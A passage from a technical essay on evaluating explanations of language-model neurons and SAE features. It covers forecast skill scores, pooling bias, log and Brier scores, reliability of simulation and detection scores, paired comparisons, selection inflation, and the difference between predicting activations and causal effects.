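Top-and-random sampling gives OpenAI's 2023 test sets a less obvious cue. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen scored a hypothetical forecast that assigns every token its passage's true average activation. This forecast doesn't distinguish between tokens within a passage, yet its correlation is 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. No real forecaster has the true averages, so 0.288 is a ceiling for forecasts that use a single value per passage. But OpenAI's files list the five top passages first, and predicting 1 throughout those five and 0 elsewhere scores 0.227. GPT-4 was not given this order, so it could not have used it.

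The pooled correlation mixes a simulator's ability to predict which passages a unit fires in with its ability to predict which tokens the unit fires on within them. Suppose a unit fires on every noun in recipes and nowhere else. The test has five recipes and five other passages of the same length, and half the tokens in each are nouns. A simulator given the explanation "recipes" predicts 1 for every token in the recipes and 0 elsewhere. Another, given "nouns", predicts 1 for every noun in all ten passages and 0 elsewhere. Both get a correlation of 0.58, even though only the first distinguishes recipes from other passages.

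Chen gives an identity that separates the two. Let *W* be the correlation between real and simulated activations after subtracting each passage's average from both, and let *B* be the correlation between the passage averages. Let η² be the share of the variance in the real activations that lies between passages, and let η′² be the same share for the simulated ones. Then

correlation = *W* √(1 − η²) √(1 − η′²) + *B* η η′.

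The first term is the within-passage part and the second is the between-passage part. They are 0 and 0.58 for the "recipes" simulator, and 0.58 and 0 for the "nouns" simulator.

The split changed how Chen read one result. Jev scored 0.197 with GPT-4's explanations for the 400 neurons, a lead of 0.037 over GPT-4's own simulations. About 0.027 of that lead came from the between-passage part and only 0.010 from the within-passage part, so Jev was mainly better at recognizing the right kind of passage. It had no lead in rank correlation.

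*Explainer—AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* describes a similar case from early work on sparse coding. Some directions in a model's internal state stayed highly active across a whole fragment of text. GPT-4's explanations distinguished those fragments from random ones but couldn't explain how activation varied within them.

### Two islands

Meteorologists meet this problem when they pool forecasts from places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where nobody can forecast anything beyond each island's usual climate. The event is a temperature above zero. If the islands' average temperatures are 1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1, the event occurs on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other. A forecaster who gives those two probabilities every day knows nothing about any particular day and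 should have no skill. But the base rate for both islands together is 50%, so a reference forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, while the forecaster's is 0.13, which gives a skill of 0.47. In their simulations, the skill kept growing as the difference between the islands' average temperatures increased.

The effect is also large for real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of US rainfall forecasts with a version of Gilbert's tornado ratio that subtracts the hits expected by chance. The score was 0.415 when they pooled every location, but about 0.28 when they scored places with similar climates together and averaged the results.

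Pooling units inflates skill when the reference forecast is their average base rate. Suppose one unit fires in 30% of windows and another in 0.1%, and a forecaster always predicts each unit's own base rate. If the evaluator uses the average base rate of 15% as the reference for both units, the forecaster has a skill of 0.17 without reading any explanation.

Pooling also gives the units very unequal weights, even with the right base rate for each. If explanations have a skill of 0.5 on the common unit and 0 on the rare one, the pooled skill is almost 0.5, because the common unit supplies over 99% of the reference penalty. The average of the two skills is 0.25. Hamill and Juras recommend calculating skill separately for each climate and then averaging, but warn that the average can be sensitive to outliers when samples are small, as they are for units with only a few firings. Another option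 is to redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere. For units, this could mean counting only activations in each unit's own top 0.1% of windows. A sensible first check is to score the reference forecast itself and confirm that its skill is zero.

The comparison with passages is less exact. A forecaster deserves no credit for knowing the local climate, since everyone on the islands knows it, but a simulator isn't told which passages have high average activations. As Chen points out, an explanation that correctly names the contexts of the top passages deserves its between-passage score. However, a pooled correlation doesn't show how much of the score comes from differences between passages, and mixing top and random passages makes the task easier than it would be in ordinary text.

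### Whether the cues changed any results

Chen also built a cleaner test for 49 GPT-2 small features. Each feature had about ten 64-token windows from web text, half random and half cut so that the peak activation could fall anywhere. Chen began each context with the model's start-of-text token because, without it, the first real token received a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation, which would have created another position cue.

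| Forecaster | Correlation on the clean windows |
|---|---|
| Jev, real explanation | 0.331 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, real explanation | 0.194 |
| Best single position for each feature, chosen using the true activations | 0.171 |
| True average of each window | 0.166 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Central token | 0.003 |

Jev clearly uses the explanations. About 0.285 of its score of 0.331 comes from within windows, so it is mostly predicting the right tokens. Its lead over the true window averages is less certain, because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests Chen ran.

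Chen proposes treating a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items and the score with a shuffled explanation does not. On the stored fuzzing runs, the language models fail this standard. When Chen gave the silent passages the same kinds of marks as the firing ones, the counting rule fell from 0.969 to 0.499, but the score of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001. Failing the standard therefore doesn't show that the models were using the marks instead of the explanations. Another scorer, gemini-2.0-flash, was 24 percentage points less likely to accept a firing passage when its central token was unmarked. It may have used that cue, although passages with off-center peaks could also be harder to judge.

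The shorter window length also helps explain Jev's higher score on the short snippets. When Chen varied window length and centering separately, shorter windows raised the average score by 0.084, while centering the peak lowered it by 0.006.

The work does not show that published rankings are wrong. Jev's scores for the 49 features had a rank correlation of 0.73 between the stored snippets and the clean windows, and a preregistered test did not find that the cue reordered features. That test may be weak, because when Chen planted a central cue in real data, the scores rose but the ranking hardly changed. It is therefore unknown whether the test would detect a real reordering. Chen also rescored the two Gemma 2 9B SAEs for which Paulo and colleagues had published a difference in fuzzing scores. Removing the cues changed the gap between them by 0.004, but the rescoring had not reproduced the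 published order.

Published scores are therefore less reliable as absolute values than as rankings, though the evidence for the rankings is also thin. Evaluators can report the score of the best explanation-free rule beside each published score with almost no compute, because such rules need no language model.

### Skill in bits

Under the log score, skill also measures information. If the unit fires, a forecast *q* gains log₂(*q*/*r*) bits over a reference forecast *r*. If the unit does not fire, the gain is log₂[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*)]. A gain of one bit means that the forecast gave the outcome twice the probability that the reference did.

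The cautious reader of the broad "stop" explanation forecasts 20% where the base rate is 0.2%. Over 10,000 windows, the gains are:

- 20 windows with "stop" where the feature fires: 6.64 bits each, or 132.9 in total.
- 80 windows with "stop" where it doesn't: −0.32 bits each, or −25.5 in total.
- 9,900 windows without "stop": 0.0029 bits each, or 28.6 in total.

The total is 136 bits. A perfect forecast would gain 208 bits, the base-rate forecast's entire log penalty. The narrow explanation gains 114 bits, and the overconfident reader of the broad explanation loses 61.

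For a calibrated forecaster, the average gain over always predicting the true base rate is the *mutual information* between the forecast and the outcome, a standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Miscalibration lowers the gain below that amount.

Bits are easier to add up than skill scores because they don't involve dividing by a tiny reference penalty. But sums of bits give more weight to units that fire often. A unit that fires half the time has a full bit per window to explain, while the "stop" feature has only 0.02. The log skill score, which is the share of the possible gain, is better for comparing units.

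### Predicting the text instead

Paulo and colleagues developed a related method called *surprisal scoring*, which reverses the direction of prediction. A language model reads an explanation and then assigns a probability to the passage itself. The information value of explanation *z* for passage *x* is

log *p*(*x* given *z*) − log *p*(*x* given a default explanation),

where the default is "Various unrelated sentences." A good explanation should make firing passages less surprising and do little for silent ones. The final score is the AUROC of the information values.

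The method therefore includes a reference forecast and a log score, but AUROC discards the size of the gain. Across 800 explanations, surprisal had a rank correlation of 0.62 with detection but only 0.15 with simulation. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.34, about half that of fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues think the setup could be improved.

Bayes' rule could turn surprisal into a forecast of firing. If the explanation made the language model imitate firing passages perfectly, and the default made it imitate silent ones perfectly, the information value would be the logarithm of the factor by which the passage changes the odds of firing. With a base rate of 0.2%, a value of 5 bits would raise the chance of firing to about 6%, and 10 bits to 67%. Real language models won't meet these conditions, and every word in the passage contributes to the information value, including the many unrelated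 to the unit, so the forecasts would need careful calibration.

### Rewarding likelihood

Lek and colleagues apply a log score more directly, to predictions of activations from explanations. They study *natural language autoencoders*, in which one language model describes an activation vector in words and a second network predicts the vector from that description. An activation vector is the list of numbers that makes up a model's internal state at one token. The usual training reward depends on the squared error of a single prediction.

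That reward can miss real information. Suppose a vector is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and an explanation correctly says that it is horizontal. Left and right average to zero, as all four directions do, so the best single guess is no better than before. The explanation still doubles the probability of the true direction, a gain of one bit. The same problem arose for a single unit at positions A and B, which had the same mean level but very different forecasts.

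The team's alternative, Flow-NLA, works as follows:

1. It adds random noise to the real activation vector.
2. A network reads the explanation and tries to identify the noise.
3. The system repeats this at many noise levels and adds up the errors. A smaller total means a higher lower bound on the log probability of the real vector given the explanation.
4. The model that writes explanations receives the part of this bound that depends on the explanation as its reward.

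In the example with four directions, this reward is about one bit higher for the "horizontal" explanation than for an uninformative one. The reward leaves out a term that is the same for every explanation of a given vector, so its values are comparable only between explanations of the same vector.

The team had first tried the *energy score*, which extends the CRPS to vectors and is also proper. As training went on, the network's sampled vectors became too similar. Outside the 64 directions in which activations vary most, the samples' variance fell from 96% to 78% of the real variance. The true distribution gets the best expected score under a proper scoring rule, but a network trained with that rule may still not learn the distribution.

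Rewarding explanations for being informative also does not make them true. Across three models, 61% to 73% of the claims in Flow-NLA's explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the source text, compared with 78% to 84% under the squared-error reward. A false claim can still help a network that has learned what such claims usually indicate, but a reader without that training could be badly misled.

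### Charging for length

None of these scores penalizes a long explanation. Paulo and colleagues believe that shorter explanations are generally more useful and plan to include length in future scores. Information theory offers a way to do this, because an explanation's length can also be measured in bits.

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies the idea to SAEs. They imagine sending a model's activations in two parts, the SAE's feature activations and the decoder that turns them back into the original state. The best SAE is the one with the shortest total message at a given accuracy. For a GPT-2 SAE with about 65 active features out of 25,000, they estimate 1,405 bits per token. An SAE with a separate feature for every possible 128-token text would be as sparse as possible, but its message would be longer, because identifying the active feature takes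 about 2,000 bits.

For an explanation of a single unit, the total would be

bits needed to write the explanation + log penalty of its forecasts in bits.

The precise "stop" explanation saves 72 more bits than the broad one over 10,000 windows. If the extra words "after *don't* or *won't*" take 40 bits to encode, a made-up but plausible figure, they are worth including. Over 5,000 windows, they would save only 36 bits, so the broad explanation would score better.

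The charge also keeps an explanation from gaining much by simply listing cases. A list of the 20 windows where the feature fires would allow perfect forecasts for those 10,000 windows, a gain of 208 bits. But even the most compact list takes about 205 bits, so the net gain is only about 3 bits. Testing on new text already solves this problem, since the list would be useless there. With a separate test set, the charge mostly just favors shorter explanations.

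The strength of that preference is partly arbitrary. The evaluator chooses a code for the words, such as the probabilities of a particular language model, and that choice affects how many bits each word takes. The length of the test matters too, because the explanation's length in bits is fixed while the savings grow with the amount of text. Over a million windows, the precise explanation would save 7,200 bits, and a 40-bit penalty would hardly matter. Evaluators who use a length penalty should therefore match the number of windows to how the explanation will be used, and report the bits gained and the length separately as well as together.

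## Comparing explanation methods: how the metric and the noise change the ranking

Researchers who propose a new method of writing explanations usually report that it outscores older ones. The new explanations may be better, but the method can also score higher because the metric (the formula that turns predictions and activations into a score) favors the kind of explanation the method tends to produce, or because the sampled passages happened to favor it.

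### Two tests for a metric

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* puts 18 metrics into a common framework. Every evaluation compares the unit's activation on each input with whether the described concept is present, according to people, a model or existing labels. In this framework, the common practice of asking people whether a description fits the most strongly activating images measures only recall.

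The researchers show how a metric can fail to single out the correct explanation, using a unit that fires on pets and six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall gives both "pet" and "animal" a perfect score, and precision gives one to "pet", "dog" and "cat". Intersection over union (IoU), the ratio Gilbert proposed for tornado forecasts in 1884, gives a perfect score only to "pet".

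Two tests generalize this example. The *missing-labels test* starts with the best available concept for a unit and deletes half of its labels at random, which simulates an explanation that is too narrow. The *extra-labels test* doubles the number of labels by adding new ones to random inputs, which simulates an explanation that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests, and a metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units.

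The table shows how often the score fell for real units in vision and language models. It also shows the size of the drop for a simulated unit that fires on 0.1% of inputs and matches its concept exactly.

| Metric | Units with a drop, missing labels | Units with a drop, extra labels | Size of drop, missing | Size of drop, extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.147 | 0.147 |
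| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.25 | 0.0008 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | 0.39 | 0.0002 |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | 0.0003 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |

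Only the first five of the 18 metrics pass. Cosine similarity is the correlation computed without first subtracting the averages. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, so it is high when precision stays high as the forecaster accepts more cases. The mean activation difference is the unit's average activation with the concept minus its average activation without it.

Rarity causes most of the failures. For units that fire on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall detects the extra labels. For a perfectly described unit with base rate *b*, doubling the labels lowers balanced accuracy by *b*/(2(1 − *b*)), which is too small to detect in a realistic test if the unit is rare.

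Correlation passes on all the data but fails with top-and-random sampling, which draws half of the inputs from the 0.2% that activate the unit most strongly. The researchers note that weighting the samples correctly would remove this problem.

Passing is only a minimum requirement. In a second experiment, the team used units with known functions, such as the output neurons of image classifiers, and checked whether each metric scored correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is near 0, correlation reached 0.88, F1 0.81, AUC 0.77 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. Cosine similarity reached 0.87, but in one model its result fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when the team added 1 to every activation. The other metrics' results stayed the same.

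### How the Brier and log scores would do

The team did not test proper scoring rules, but it is easy to derive how these rules score a perfectly described unit. Suppose first that a literal reader forecasts 100% for every labeled window and 0% for the rest. The Brier score is then one minus accuracy. Missing labels raise it from 0 to *b*/2, and extra labels raise it from 0 to *b*. Both increases are small for a rare unit, so the raw Brier score fails both tests.

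Dividing by the penalty of the base-rate forecast, *b*(1 − *b*), solves this. The skill score then falls by 1/(2(1 − *b*)) with missing labels and by 1/(1 − *b*) with extra ones, which is about 0.5 and 1 for any rare unit.

A calibrated reader does better on broad explanations. With extra labels, half of the labeled windows are firing ones, so this reader forecasts 50% for each. With missing labels, the reader forecasts 100% for the labeled windows and a small probability, (*b*/2)/(1 − *b*/2), for the others. At a base rate of 0.1%, the results are:

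| Score | Drop, missing labels | Drop, extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Brier, literal reader | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| Brier skill, literal reader | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier skill, calibrated reader | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Log skill, literal reader | infinite | infinite |
| Log skill, calibrated reader | 0.54 | 0.18 |

Brier skill passes both tests and, with a calibrated reader, penalizes the two errors equally. Log skill also passes at any realistic base rate, but it penalizes the narrow explanation three times as heavily as the broad one. The same bias put the broad "stop" explanation ahead on log score. The bias grows as units get rarer, because the drop for extra labels is roughly 2 ln 2 / (1 + ln(1/*b*)), which falls to 0.09 for a unit that fires once in a million windows.

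### When the winner depends on the metric

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compares three kinds of SAE on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The average scores of their features were:

| Model and SAE | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Standard | 0.756 | 0.658 |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.682 | 0.657 |
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 0.602 | 0.678 |
| Apertus-8B, Matryoshka | 0.675 | 0.619 |
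| Apertus-8B, Standard | 0.637 | 0.618 |
| Apertus-8B, BatchTopK | 0.508 | 0.700 |

On both models, the SAE with the lowest simulation score has the highest detection score. Someone who ran only one of the tests could therefore recommend the SAE that ranks last on the other.

The ranking of methods for writing explanations can also depend on the metric. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared their own trained explainer with four other sources of explanations, at two layers in each of three models. They measured whether a language model could use an explanation to write text that activates the feature (generative accuracy), how well the explanation captured activating inputs (input score), and how well it reflected the feature's effect on the model's output (output score). Their explainer had the best generative accuracy in all six cases and led on each of the other two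 metrics in five. The order of the other methods varied more. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat those by GPT-5 on generative accuracy, 40.0 to 38.9, but lost on the input score, 71.3 to 77.0.

A method with a large enough lead can stay ahead when the evaluator changes. In the first version of their study of vision models, Oikarinen and colleagues scored five explanation methods by correlation, once using SigLIP to label whether each concept was present and once using human raters. The human results below use the aggregation method that leaves SigLIP's outputs out of the prior.

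| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, people | ViT-B-16, SigLIP | ViT-B-16, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column, and the full order on ViT-B-16 is the same for both evaluators. On ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect ranks fourth with SigLIP and second with people. Every column uses the same metric, so the columns show how well the evaluators agree but not how the ranking would change under another metric. The team suspects that the methods based on large language models did poorly because they describe only the strongest activations. If so, these methods might do better under recall, which earlier human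 studies measured.

The winner, this version of Linear Explanations, also had an advantage in the automated test because it was trained on SigLIP's labels and the test used SigLIP to score the explanations. On ViT-B-16, it scored 61% higher than CLIP-Dissect in the SigLIP test, but only 23% higher when people rated the explanations.

For language models, Paulo and colleagues checked their scores against human ratings of 81 explanations. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was only 0.32 for a method that needs much less computation and compares numerical representations of the explanation and the passages. If the scores were normally distributed, the rank correlations between them given earlier would mean that fuzzing and simulation order a random pair of explanations the same way about 78% of the time. Detection and simulation would do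 so 65% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Averages over hundreds of features can agree much better, as long as the metrics don't share a bias for or against one of the methods.

### How much of a score is noise

Even with a fixed metric, a feature's score can change when someone repeats the evaluation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and *purity*, which checks whether the passages with strong activations fit the explanation. The team aimed for about 250 active features per experiment and varied one choice at a time:

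- the corpus (general web text from the Pile or C4, Wikipedia, or computer code)
- the passages, with five random draws of 10 from each feature's 100 strongest
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the explanation, with three paraphrases of each original

They summarized reliability with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature gets the same score each time and about 0 if a feature's scores are no more alike than scores from different features. Many researchers consider values below 0.5 poor. In each cell, the first value is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

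| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

When the corpus changes, a change in score may reflect a real difference, since a feature can behave differently in code and in prose. Simulation scores also lose almost all their reliability when new passages are drawn from the same corpus, which should hardly affect them. One Pythia-160M feature had nearly identical explanations in all five draws, each about algebraic equations. Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

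For simulation on Pythia-160M, drawing new passages changed almost the entire list of the ten "best explained" features. Lists from different draws shared slightly fewer features than the average of 0.4 expected by chance when choosing ten from 239. With paraphrases instead of new passages, the lists shared about seven features.

In the text, the team attributes 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M to the random draw of passages and less than 7% to the type of SAE. Their detailed table gives 50% and 2%. Both sets of figures support the conclusion that the choice of passages matters far more than the type of SAE. The table's shares add up to about 100% even though they leave out lasting differences between features, so they are best read as a comparison of the listed factors.

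Much of this variance seems to come from something that shifted the scores of all the features together in each draw. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score over all features was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. Apertus-8B shows almost the same pattern, from 0.46 in the third draw to −0.13 in the fifth. If luck affected each feature separately, it would nearly cancel in an average over more than 200 features, leaving differences of a few hundredths. One possible cause of the shared shift is a random seed that picked the same positions from every feature's list of passages.

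A shift like this does no harm if a researcher scores both methods on the same draw, but scoring one on the third draw and the other on the fifth would give the first a lead of about 0.6 just because the draws differ.

Removing the shift doesn't make individual scores reliable. A rough calculation from the published averages, spreads and reliabilities gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.12 for Pythia-160M and 0.04 for Apertus-8B after subtracting each draw's average. Ten passages are too few because the published simulation prompt produces one number per passage, and a correlation over ten numbers has a standard error of about 0.3, as large as the spread between features within a draw. By the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, a reliability of 0.5 would take about 75 passages per feature on Pythia-160M and 230 on Apertus-8B.

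Fuzzing's low reliability may be due to this particular setup and not to fuzzing in general. The average fuzzing score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, close to guessing, so the features had few real differences for the test to detect. In the work of Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing scores were well above guessing.

The team recommends repeating the evaluation on several draws and reporting the intraclass correlation and the overlap between the top lists. They also found that similar explanations often received very different scores, so checking whether the explanations stay similar cannot replace repeating the evaluation.

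### A fair comparison

The best protection against shared shifts is to compare the methods case by case. For two explanation methods on the same units, the steps are:

1. Choose the main score and the comparisons of interest in advance.
2. Give both methods the same test passages, simulator, model version and prompt.
3. For every unit and window, subtract one method's penalty from the other's. Apply any selection weights.
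4. Average the differences within each unit and divide by the penalty of that unit's base-rate forecast, which gives a difference in skill.
5. Average over units, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling documents.

Pairing the two methods' scores on each unit helps because some units are hard for any method to explain. Suppose each method's skill varies across 100 units with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the two methods' skills have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference in average skill is 0.042 if the evaluator ignores the pairing and 0.019 if the evaluator uses it, so pairing lets the evaluator detect a lead less than half as large.

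In the vision study, human raters' judgments on ViT-B-16 gave Linear Explanations a score of 0.151 and CLIP-Dissect 0.123, with standard errors of 0.018 and 0.016. If the scores are treated as independent, the gap is only 1.2 standard errors. But Oikarinen and colleagues tested both methods on the same 100 neurons, so a paired analysis could well be more decisive. Without one, the best evidence for Linear Explanations is that it came first on both models.

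Step 5 resamples documents because tokens from the same document are not independent, which can also make calibration bands too narrow. Suppose a test has 100 documents of 64 tokens each, and the penalty differences of two tokens from the same document have a correlation of 0.2. The 6,400 tokens then carry as much information as 6,400 / (1 + 63 × 0.2), or about 470, independent tokens. An interval that ignores this correlation will be almost four times too narrow.

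To resample, the evaluator draws 100 documents from the original 100 with replacement, keeping all windows of a document together and using the same draw for every unit. The evaluator then recomputes the average difference, and repeats both steps a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is a reasonable interval for the difference on similar text. To make a claim about untested units, the evaluator must also resample the units. For rare units, the whole difference may come from a handful of documents, which makes the interval unreliable.

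Economists solved a similar problem for forecasts made one after another. The Diebold–Mariano test, from 1995, looks only at the series of penalty differences and makes no assumptions about how the forecasters work. It divides the average difference by a standard error that includes the correlation between nearby times. If *c*₀ is the variance of the differences and *c*ₖ is the covariance between differences *k* steps apart, the variance of the average over *n* steps is approximately

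(*c*₀ + 2*c*₁ + 2*c*₂ + …) / *n*.

If the correlation halves with each step, the sum is three times *c*₀, so the correct standard error is 1.7 times the naive one. The same formula works on one long text. With many separate documents, resampling is simpler because it doesn't require deciding how many steps to include.

An evaluator comparing whole SAEs can't pair their units, because different SAEs have different features. The evaluator can still use the same documents for both SAEs and resample those documents together, which removes some of the shared noise.

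The last problem is the number of comparisons. Five methods form ten pairs. If the methods were equally good and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false "significant" result at the 5% level would be 40%. With four metrics there would be 40 tests, and the chance would be 87% if they were all independent. Holm's method is a simple correction that compares the smallest of ten *p*-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. To find which of thousands of units a new method explains better, it is more practical to limit the expected share of reported discoveries that are false, for example with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

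### Choosing or training explanations by their score

Many pipelines generate several explanations for each unit and keep the one with the highest score. This is a sensible way to get better explanations, but the winning score is too high because it partly reflects luck on the passages used for scoring.

Suppose the explanations an explainer writes for one unit have a true balanced accuracy of 0.75 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The evaluator tests each on equal numbers of firing and silent passages, keeps the best, and later measures it on new text. If luck is independent between explanations, the expected results are approximately:

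| Explanations to choose from | Winning score, 40 passages | Same explanation on new text | Winning score, 400 passages | Same explanation on new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Only about a third of the apparent improvement is real with 40 passages, compared with 84% with 400, where the chosen explanation is also better. In practice, the inflation is usually somewhat smaller, because the candidates are scored on the same passages and so share some of the noise. It will still make a method that picks the best of ten explanations seem to beat an equally good method that writes only one, unless both are tested on new passages.

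The same thing happens when someone selects runs instead of explanations. The feature for algebraic equations averaged a simulation score of 0.26 over five runs, but reporting only the best run would give 0.73 for practically the same explanation.

The score can also be used to train an explainer. He et al. first fine-tune a language model on Neuronpedia's explanations. For each new feature, this model writes several candidate explanations, and a second model writes texts that fit each one. A candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. They then train the explainer to prefer the top candidate over one that scored clearly lower. The improved explainer writes new candidates for a second round of training.

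He and colleagues test on features that the explainer did not see in training, so it can't benefit from memorized answers. But the metric is still biased, because the training score rewards an explanation if a single generated text activates the feature strongly, regardless of all the other text on which the feature fires. An explanation that is far too narrow can get a perfect score, much as it would under precision.

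In one of the team's examples, the trained explainer's explanation of a Gemma-2-9B feature mentioned the Dart programming language and named the file "package:flutter/foundation.dart". A text that repeated this file name produced an activation of 135.5, above the maximum of 80.6 listed for the feature. Neuronpedia's vaguer explanation, about code and web development, led to a text with an activation of 0. The Dart explanation identifies something that activates the feature, but the experiment doesn't show how often the feature fires on anything else.

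The published results fit this concern, though they don't prove it. The trained explainer's average lead over its best rival was 5.6 points on generative accuracy, the metric closest to its training score, compared with 2.8 on the input score and 3.9 on the output score. Because it also led on average on the other two metrics, the training probably did more than raise the score it was rewarded for.

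A careful evaluator therefore needs three separate sets of documents: one for writing explanations, one for choosing among them or training the explainer, and one for the final score. The final test should also use a different simulator from the one used in training, and at least one metric that penalizes the error the training score ignores. For an explainer trained on generated text, that metric is recall on ordinary text, including weak activations. An evaluator who adjusts the method after seeing the final score and then tests again is using the third set for selection, and needs new documents for the next result.

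## What a good forecast does not show

The scores described so far count an explanation as good if it forecasts activation well. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* explicitly defines the goal as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. A low penalty for the explanation "fires on the names of months" doesn't establish that the unit affects what the model writes about months, or that the model learned the concept in training, though a reader may conclude either.

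### Prediction and cause

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) raised this problem in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, soon after OpenAI released its explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They first tested the explanations as forecasts, using a sample of 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each in a sentence, where the explanation predicted the neuron would fire. To find firings that the explanation missed, the team searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fit the explanation.

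The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56, compared with an average F1 of 0.00 for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron labeled "days of the week" did not activate on a sentence about Thursday.

These figures don't describe ordinary text exactly, because the test gives every listed phrase equal weight. Suppose an explanation names the years 2000 and 2001, but the neuron fires only on "2000". Its precision in this test is 0.5, but it would be 0.9 in a corpus where "2000" is nine times as common as "2001". The F1 scores had a correlation of only −0.1 with OpenAI's scores, but this is weak evidence against OpenAI's scores, which were all between 0.8 and 1. Even so, these explanations were among the best available, and they missed half of the firings.

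The second test was causal. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers ran the model on "The year after 2000 is", copied the activations of some neurons, and inserted them while the model processed the first prompt. If those neurons encode the year, the answer should change to 2001.

The team tested groups of neurons with similar explanations, covering numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. They changed a growing share of the neurons in a layer, picking them at random, by GPT-4's explanation scores, or by how closely their activations followed the concept's tokens in the test inputs. Picking by GPT-4's scores worked about as well as random picking, except for a small advantage on numbers. The team found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer.

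But neurons whose activations followed the concept had by far the largest causal effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed it most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. So a neuron's activations were useful for predicting its causal effect, and GPT-4's explanations seem to have failed at least partly because they predicted activations poorly.

Later work on SAE features gives more direct evidence that what activates a feature can differ from what the feature does to the model's output. In *steering*, a researcher amplifies a feature while the model generates text, to push the text toward some topic. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) projects each feature onto the model's vocabulary to find the tokens it promotes. Features steered well when these tokens matched their effect on the generated text, but were relatively ineffective when the tokens matched only the text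 that activated them, even if the features looked relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that choosing features only by how well their activations correlate with the desired behavior is suboptimal. A good forecast of a feature's activation is therefore not enough reason to choose that feature for steering.

### Activation and effect

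Ablation scoring, the 2023 method that puts simulated activations into the model, measures errors by their effect on the model's output. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in simpler notation is

ablation score = 1 − E[*D*(output with simulated activations, original output)] / E[*D*(output with mean activation, original output)].

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. E is the average over texts. The mean activation is the reference forecast.

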